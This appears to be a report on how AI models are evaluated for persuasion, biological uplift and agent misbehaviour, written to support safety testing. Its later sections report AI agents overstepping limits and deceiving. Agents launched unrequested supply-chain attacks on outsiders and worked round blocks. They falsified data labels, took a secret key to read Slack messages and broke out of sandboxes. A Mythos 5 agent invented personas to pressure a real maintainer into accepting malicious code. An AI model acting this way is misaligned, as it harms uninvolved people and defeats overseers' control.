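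Testing how far propaganda spreads among real people is difficult to do ethically. Kowal and colleagues note that an undisclosed persuasion study on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView raised serious ethical concerns. Outside testers can measure how persuasive a model is in an experiment and how well it organises a campaign in a simulation, but only platforms and investigators can see how far an actual campaign spreads.

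### Does the model slant its own answers?

A model can influence politics even when nobody asks it for propaganda. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political conversations with chatbots shifted people's views. A small slant repeated across that many conversations could reach more people than most influence operations.

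Testers usually look for slant by sending the model matching requests from opposing sides, such as the best case for higher immigration and the best case for lower immigration. Raters with different politics then compare the quality, length, warnings and refusals without knowing which model wrote the answers. A consistent difference shows that the model treats the sides differently, but it doesn't prove bias by itself, because the evidence on a factual question may favour one side. Organisers should therefore score factual questions for accuracy and compare the sides only on questions of values.

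A model can also pass this test by flattering everyone. If it praises each party to that party's own supporters, it might look balanced on average while making both groups more certain of their views. xAI checked for flattery by giving Grok 4.20 pairs of conversations that differed only in what the user claimed to believe. The answers differed substantially in 35% of pairs, about the same as for Grok 4. The pairs were not specifically political, but the method would work well for political topics.

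In a related pre-release test by Google, a simulated user asked Gemini 3 Pro for help with a decision. The model had no instructions to persuade, but it used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This is a reason for concern about unprompted influence, although the test did not look for a preference between parties.

Outside testers are particularly useful here because the developer may be the source of a model's political slant. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The Grok 4.20 card includes no test of political slant, even though xAI offers the model on X, where users bring Grok into political arguments.

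### Where campaigning ends

Most political persuasion is legitimate. A candidate's volunteer may ask for a leaflet, a list of likely supporters or a speech that frightens people about a hospital closure. A model that refused all of this would put small campaigns at a disadvantage to rivals who can pay consultants. A model's willingness to argue on FAR.AI's "controversial" topics is therefore not obviously a failure, and the same ability also raised money for Save the Children.

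Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. Their list of manipulative techniques includes false promises, false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt.

This distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply to a single message. The speech about the hospital appeals to fear, which may be reasonable if the hospital is about to close. A calm message full of invented statistics, however, may use none of the listed techniques. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a test that counts only emotional pressure would miss an effective kind of propaganda.

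Testers learn more by varying one feature of a request at a time. They can ask for the same leaflet with true claims and with false ones, under a party's own name and under that of an invented citizens' group, or to get people to vote and to keep them at home. The model should help with the honest version in each pair and refuse the deceptive one. Experienced campaigners from several parties should review the pairs first, because they know which tactics are routine and will notice if the test treats only their opponents' methods as propaganda.

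## Testing for biological uplift

Uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what comparable people can do without it. If 12 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a model and 8 of 100 complete it with only the internet, the uplift is 4 percentage points, or a 1.5-fold increase. It helps to know both the difference and the ratio. A threefold rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 adds two successes for every 10,000 people who try, while a 1.5-fold rise from 30% to 45% adds 1,500.

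A frightening answer does not show uplift by itself. Suppose a tester asks why an experiment with a dangerous virus keeps failing, and the model gives a correct and detailed diagnosis. The model has added very little if a search engine finds the same diagnosis in five minutes, and nothing if the user lacks the manual skill to act on it. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) points out that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. If a project has ten steps and the model is right about each one 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

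Testers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook dangerous help because it looks dull. An answer about how to store a chemical might save a novice a month of failed attempts, but a tester looking for alarming text would miss it.

The result also depends on who gets the help. According to *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI sees two main routes to misuse, in which a model either teaches beginners or makes experts faster and more capable. Researchers can learn little about one group by testing the other.

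Anthropic argues that testers should study real people and compare the model with the internet, the most accessible alternative. Tests that do this are slow and expensive, so developers rely mostly on cheaper ones that leave out the people, the comparison or both.

### Asking experts

In its 2023 project, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who learned to converse with its model, jailbreak it and judge its answers. The model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers rarely in most areas but more often in some. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but could become a real danger within two to three years.

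The experts could tell whether an answer was right, but nobody in the project worked without the model, so the comparison with the internet was an informed guess. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since it called for repeated experiments comparing models with a search engine.

The expert panels that OpenAI used for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025 also relied on judgement. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert and a novice, and noted where it gave real help with a step and where it only summarised. These notes can help organisers decide which part of a task deserves a proper trial. The novice scores are weaker evidence, because a virologist who has handled cells for 20 years may not remember which parts were once hard.

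Experts are probably better at judging uplift to themselves, because they know roughly how they would do a task without the model. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, its own specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned a helpful-only version. They reported meaningful uplift for experts on dual-use tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), and they occasionally received potentially hazardous information. But nobody timed them with and without the model, so the size of the uplift is unknown.

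### Testing what the model knows

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the hardest version, the model has to pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. Virologists average about 22%.

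That human score is low partly because the questions are hard and the marking is strict. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts could take 15 to 30 minutes per question and use anything except AI or their colleagues. That included the internet, so a model that beats them can recall or work out answers that a professional could not find quickly.

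Models passed this mark some time ago. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled in that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on SecureBio's test in its plainer configuration.

These figures are not strictly comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the text questions, because the other 172 need images, and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the full test. Refusals can also distort scores. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its other tests but did better than most models on the questions they answered. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer would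 understate what these models knew.

By May 2025, Anthropic considered the VCT saturated because even its previous model had beaten the experts. The test can still rank models but can no longer show whether one has reached expert level. SecureBio has therefore built harder tests, including World-Class Bio, which covers facts that only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

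A knowledge test measures the model alone, so it doesn't measure uplift. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which details to give the model, and may not notice if its answer is wrong.

### Giving the model a longer task

Agent tasks are closer to real work. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic used two long virology tasks that combined genetic design with laboratory instructions. It decided beforehand that a score below 50% would be reassuring and a score above 80% would suggest dangerous ability. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

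The 83% is the best of five attempts, which is a fair measure only if the attacker could recognise the best one. In a separate test of creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but its score rose to 81% when testers took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average there because an attacker couldn't check which answers were correct. The same objection applies to the 83%, at least for a novice, although it makes sense to use the higher score as a precaution when the purpose is to rule out danger.

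SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol three kinds of agent task. One was the DNA screening task on which the helpful-only version set a record. In another, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and it recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. In the third, a protein-design task, it refused the highest-level planning steps but outperformed every other model on the rest.

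These results matter most where an agent can do the entire job, because the user's lack of skill then makes little difference. They are much weaker evidence about bench work in a laboratory, where a person still has to move the liquids and notice contamination.

### Planning trials

A planning trial includes people and a comparison group, but the participants only write plans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

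The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports these results as an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

Anthropic's threat analysis set the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times and the start of significant additional risk at 5 times. No group could have reached 5 times in this trial, because even a perfect score is only 4 times the 25% baseline. An uplift of 2.8 times corresponds to a score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group was only seven percentage points below that.

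With so few people, that gap could easily be chance. Anthropic gives a spread of 13 points around both averages but doesn't say how it calculated the spread. The STREAM reporting standard is meant to prevent this kind of omission. If 13 is the standard deviation among nine people per group, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from below 2 times to above 3.5 times. The trial therefore can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2.8.

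Every participant also made at least one critical failure. A plan that scores 63% but fails at an essential step achieves no more than one that scores 25%, so counting these failures may be more informative than averaging scores. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the counts for a later virology trial. People working with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and none produced a complete protocol. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that differences of about one failure may be noise.

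Few developers had run such trials by mid-2025. A July 2025 comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, ran a broader trial in 2025 in which novices worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Some problems took up to 13 hours. The participants with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the roughly 3.4-fold increase in accuracy.

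On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, more than the expert average, while novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not making full use of them. Novices with models were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, and acting on the wrong answers in a real experiment could waste weeks.

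The trial has some weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, and some participants already had experience testing models and writing prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder novices, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with them. But if the other question sets are as free of explicitly hazardous material as the VCT, there was little for the safeguards to block, and the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

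### The laboratory trial

Researchers have to put novices in a laboratory to find out whether better answers lead to better laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience came to 39 four-hour sessions in Massachusetts. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

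The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants got safety training and a short course in using AI, but no scientific instructions. They had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%), a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

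Nine successes are too few to measure the difference precisely. Hong and colleagues first put a 95% range around each group's success rate, which works out at 2.0% to 12.6% with models and 2.8% to 14.5% without. Newcombe's method then combines the distances from each observed rate to the ends of its range:

- Lower limit: −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9 points
- Upper limit: −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.8²) = +6.9 points

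The table shows what this interval rules out at the 95% level, taking 6.6% as the success rate without models.

| True effect of the models | Success rate with models | Does the trial exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 1.6% | No |
| No effect | 6.6% | No |
| 5 points better | 11.6% | No |
| Success doubles | 13.2% | No, but only just |
| 10 points better | 16.6% | Yes |
| 21.6 points better | 28.2% | Yes |

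The last row shows the improvement the researchers designed the trial to detect. They had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without models and 40.4% with them.

As a ratio, the result is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This leaves more room for a large effect than the result in percentage points does, because the success rate without models is uncertain. For example, the trial can't exclude true rates of 4% without models and 10% with them, an uplift of 2.5 times. The researchers had planned for an improvement of 2.15 times, which the trial excludes in percentage points but not as a ratio. The trial found no significant difference, but this doesn't show that models don't help.

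Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small, estimating that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had, by the same kind of calculation they used to plan the trial.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people in the trial would succeed without models and 27% with them. Both predictions were too high, and the error was much larger for people with models. This is relevant when judging an expert panel's estimate of novice uplift.

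### Smaller signs of uplift

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without them. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this comparison is less reliable because people chose whether to keep coming. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner, and across all the tasks it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

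Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimates that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the estimate is better treated as a starting point for the next trial than as a finding.

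The same statistical model estimates an uplift of only 1.32 times for the three core tasks together. One likely reason is that DNA assembly, where the AI models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, showed no benefit. Multiplying the single-task figure of 1.42 times across three tasks would overstate the uplift at 2.9 times, slightly above the limit that Anthropic used.

The next table compares three studies that used models of roughly the same generation.

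| Task | Without models | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Written plan, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

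The ratio gets smaller as the tasks move from the computer to the laboratory. The studies had different participants and scoring, so the ratios aren't closely comparable. The cell-growing ratio also had little room to rise, since more than half of the people succeeded without models. But the pattern is still strong enough to take seriously, and a developer that reports only the first two rows gives an incomplete picture.

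One reason may be that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over time, people who used the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

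The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as buying materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants could also do the tasks separately instead of taking one product from start to finish. The results don't show whether a model would help more or less with these parts of the work than with the tasks tested.

### From results to a release decision

Developers have to decide before they have good evidence, so the decision depends heavily on how they handle uncertainty. The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was mixed. The result of Anthropic's planning trial was just under the 2.8 limit, while the model scored just over 80% on one of the two agent tasks. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the 27 that would have caused concern. After three days with the model, Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in some parts of the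 process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the level of danger it calls ASL-3. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes this as the level at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons such as pandemic viruses. It quotes Anthropic calling the stronger safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action". Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70 times and weaker results elsewhere, stayed below the threshold.

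OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT Agent two months later. It treated the agent as having "High" biological capability and switched on the matching safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It also noted that its tests gave only a lower bound on the agent's capability, since better prompting or further training might bring out more.

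Both companies asked whether they could rule out danger, instead of waiting for proof of it. This is the right approach when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it means that an inconclusive trial can't clear a model. The laboratory trial's upper bound of 2.62 times is just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but Anthropic's limit applies to uplift across the whole process of acquiring a weapon. The trial covered only three laboratory tasks, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a pass.

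In their latest system cards (for GPT-6 Astra and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1), OpenAI and Anthropic also have to judge whether a model has reached their higher thresholds, which mostly concern new weapons rather than known ones. A trial with undergraduates provides almost no evidence on this. An uplift trial with experts would be more relevant, but so few people have the necessary skills that organisers could hardly find 350 for each group.

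Developers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as OpenAI's prediction tests on proteins and viruses. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also ran a trial of catastrophic scenarios, according to *Section 2*, and no plan was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. A plan can improve greatly with the model's help and still be likely to fail.

Developers often use the results to choose a model's safeguards and customers, not just to decide whether to release it. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of SecureBio's high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Tests of capability and safeguards belong together, because the more a model could help an attacker, the more reliable its safeguards have to be.

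### Why laboratory trials lag behind models

The laboratory trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. Starting the trial to publishing the results took nearly eight months, not counting the time needed for ethics approval, safety checks and recruitment. By comparison, SecureBio had four business days with Astra. No developer could fit a trial like this into the usual testing time before a release.

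Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Astra is more than a year newer than any of the models available at the start, and scores on knowledge tests have kept rising. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because there are newer tools built specifically for biology and novices are likely to get better at using AI.

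The results therefore probably understate how much current models could help without safeguards, but nobody knows by how much. Higher test scores don't necessarily lead to better laboratory work, as the trial showed. A model that designs DNA correctly might remove one of the main obstacles the participants faced, but still not help someone who keeps contaminating the cells.

Organisers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, a set of tasks and an approved protocol ready, then enrolling a new group every few months with the latest models. They should include a new comparison group each time, although reusing the old one would be cheaper, because the internet changes too. Search engines now include AI answers, for example, which the researchers had to block. When most participants fail, recording each step they complete, as Hong and colleagues did, gives more information than a final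 pass or fail.

A bigger obstacle may be that developers have little reason to pay for such trials. Once a company has decided to treat its models as dangerous in biology, proof of novice uplift would mostly confirm the need for safeguards it already has. Finding little uplift could be more useful, because it might justify giving scientists more freedom. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, did help fund the 2025 trial, with two charitable funders. It would have to pay for a trial more than four times as large to settle whether models double a novice's chances.

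## Testing agents for hacking, deception and unauthorised action

In the laboratory trial, the models made suggestions that people had to carry out themselves. An agent carries out its own plans, so testers have to judge its actions as well as its text. An agent may work on a network for many hours, and most of its commands look harmless individually. The most harmful ones may affect a system that wasn't mentioned in the task.

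### How an agent test works

The tester builds an environment, such as a copy of an office network or an inbox of invented emails. It usually sits inside a sandbox, a sealed-off set of machines meant to keep the agent from reaching anything else. The tester then gives the agent a goal, some tools, rules on what it may access, and a budget, often counted in tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Afterwards, the tester examines the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results.

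An agent may reach the goal by a route the tester never intended, so the outcome alone can mislead. AISI, the British institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A tester who counted only successes would credit the model with skills it hadn't used.

Agents can also learn a lot about their environment. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this can probably also tell that it is being tested.

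Testers use this kind of set-up to measure ability and propensity. Ability is whether a model can do something harmful when told to. To measure it, the tester orders the attack, switches off safeguards and allows a generous budget, because the aim is to find the most the model can do. Propensity is whether the model does something harmful when nobody has asked it to. To measure this, the tester sets a legitimate task, leaves a forbidden shortcut within reach and watches whether the agent takes it.

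It is easy to confuse a model's ability to carry out an attack with its willingness to disobey. A model that breaks into a simulated bank on instruction has shown skill but has not disobeyed. Testers should count attempted forbidden attacks as well as successful ones, because a model that never completes one may have tried and failed.

### What models can do in a simulated network

AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, first with questions in a chat window and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

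These challenges test skills in isolation, while a real intruder must complete dozens of connected steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Counting completed steps lets evaluators distinguish a model that gets stuck at step 5 from one that gets stuck at step 30.

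Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch Observatory's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank models with such close results.

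The agents had advantages. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it network access, but that the test couldn't show how it would do against good defences. However, scores were still rising when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might get further.

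Where a model fails also matters. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure provided almost no evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building one. It expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test is a cyber range called "Zero Energy", which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has strong access controls and automated protection on its machines, and AISI did not plant a way through. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*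 reports the results that AISI announced in December 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The models' cyber safeguards were off, and no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. Most importantly, an error in the range's configuration let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The result therefore shows what the two models could do from inside a network, and AISI plans to test the outside and inside starting points separately. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity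 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably get into any well-protected organisation.

A perfect score on one range also doesn't mean that a model will succeed at other hacking tasks. On Irregular's challenges with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol at every level except the top one. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A buyer would probably overestimate the model after reading only about Zero Energy, or underestimate it after reading only about Irregular's hardest level.

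Old tests can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Anyone who tests an agent on real software needs a plan for handling such discoveries, because they can be valuable to criminals.

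### Deception

Almost any capable model can write a false sentence, so tests for deception mostly measure propensity. Apollo Research puts an agent in a situation where it could deceive and checks whether it strategically misrepresents, omits or hides something its users or developers would want to know.

Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six such environments. It had access for three days, and on two of those days it could run the model in bulk and read its chain of thought. In one environment, the agent handled data for a simulated research project on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

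Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with an explanation of how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models, and Astra falsified nothing. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck. The explanation seems to have prevented the falsification. That is encouraging, but also slightly worrying, because people who use agents seldom explain why accurate records matter.

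One hundred runs is a small sample, but the gap between 36% and 0.17% is far too wide to be due to chance. The low figure is harder to interpret, because Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo had little time. Apollo therefore believes that the low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. That caution is sensible even after 30,000 runs, because more runs of the same task can't show how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

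OpenAI has a much simpler test of its own for deception that doesn't require a scheme. It gives the model a task that needs a web search but makes the search tool unavailable, and the model fails if its final message doesn't admit this. Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. For a business that relies on an agent's reports, this kind of failure is probably more relevant than the falsified welfare data, because tools often break.

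### Attacks that nobody asked for

A supply-chain attack tampers with a piece of software to reach the people who rely on it. AISI tested whether Astra would attempt one without being asked. It gave the model a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra was allowed to attack only the systems in the challenge. Other language models simulated the internet by generating a response to each command, so Astra could not affect any real systems.

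In a test by AISI, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on outsiders in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI tested Astra before its public release with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, so the result shows how the model itself behaves, not what customers would be likely to see.

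OpenAI's system card, published 25 days earlier, has lower figures from AISI's work. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% probably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting, so it helps to name the source when quoting either figure.

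Clearer instructions about what was off limits cut the attack rate thirtyfold, to 0.4% of runs. But testers run agents in large batches, and at that rate, a batch of 122 independent runs has about a 39% chance of producing at least one attack.

Astra, the newest model, was the most inclined to attack, but it often asked for permission first. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The result shows what might happen when a user leaves a long task running unattended, but not how Astra would respond to a clear "no", since nobody in the simulation refused.

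This finding is hard to square with other tests of the same two models.

| Unrequested behaviour | Who tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted, forbidden target during a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working round a warning or block in an office task | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
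| Falsifying research data | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing a supply-chain attack on outsiders | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol in four rows and much worse in the last. Ability may explain part of this. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so it may also be worse at finishing an attack it has begun. But AISI found more unsanctioned attack activity of several kinds from Astra, not just more completed attacks, so ability is unlikely to explain all of it.

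The situations also differ. OpenAI's forbidden target was part of the test's own infrastructure, and OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training when they come up in other tasks. That training may have affected how the model treated the planted target but not how it treated strangers on the internet. No experiment has confirmed this explanation. Either way, a model's propensity to misbehave seems to depend so heavily on the situation that a single figure for how "well behaved" it is would mislead.

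Tests that resemble everyday use give a better picture of how a model behaves in it. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had both models continue each one with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, for example, it took a service's secret key and read Slack messages with it. These rates are far lower than those in the table because nobody had designed the tasks to provoke such behaviour. The tasks also came from OpenAI's staff, whose work may not resemble a customer's.

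### When the test reaches real people

One of the most serious real cases of this kind happened during AISI's own testing. In July 2026, the institute ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

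Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs affected each other, which makes these rates less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to use, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The developers it targeted had nothing to do with the test, but the agent had mistaken coincidental matches for evidence that they were involved, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

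A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the code and warned the maintainer. The agent argued with him through two accounts, and he began to doubt his judgement before confirming he was right, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He did not realise he was arguing with a machine. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

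AISI ended every run within about an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July. The alert came from general monitoring of the institute's systems because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents.

The agents had not escaped from anything, which makes this case different from two others that came to light the same month.

| Evaluation | How the agents got out | Whom they reached |
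|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal hacking test | They broke out of the test environment | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Somebody had left the internet connected by mistake | Three organisations |
| AISI's comparison of ranges | AISI had allowed internet access | Open-source developers and others |

In the Anthropic cases, the testers had incorrectly told the model that it was in a simulation with no network access, according to *Модель Mythos від Anthropic створювала фейкові особистості для обману людей* in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. An agent that believes this has some reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise. Irregular tests models for several leading developers, so even experienced testers can make this mistake. Anyone who commissions such a test should agree in writing on who checks that the network is closed, and check it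 again before each batch of runs.

Other companies have had similar problems. An incident involving Meta's Muse Spark exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents.

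### Did the agent think it was a game?

The transcripts contain mixed evidence on whether Mythos 5 took the developers for characters in a simulation, which would be the natural defence of its behaviour. At one point the agent reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

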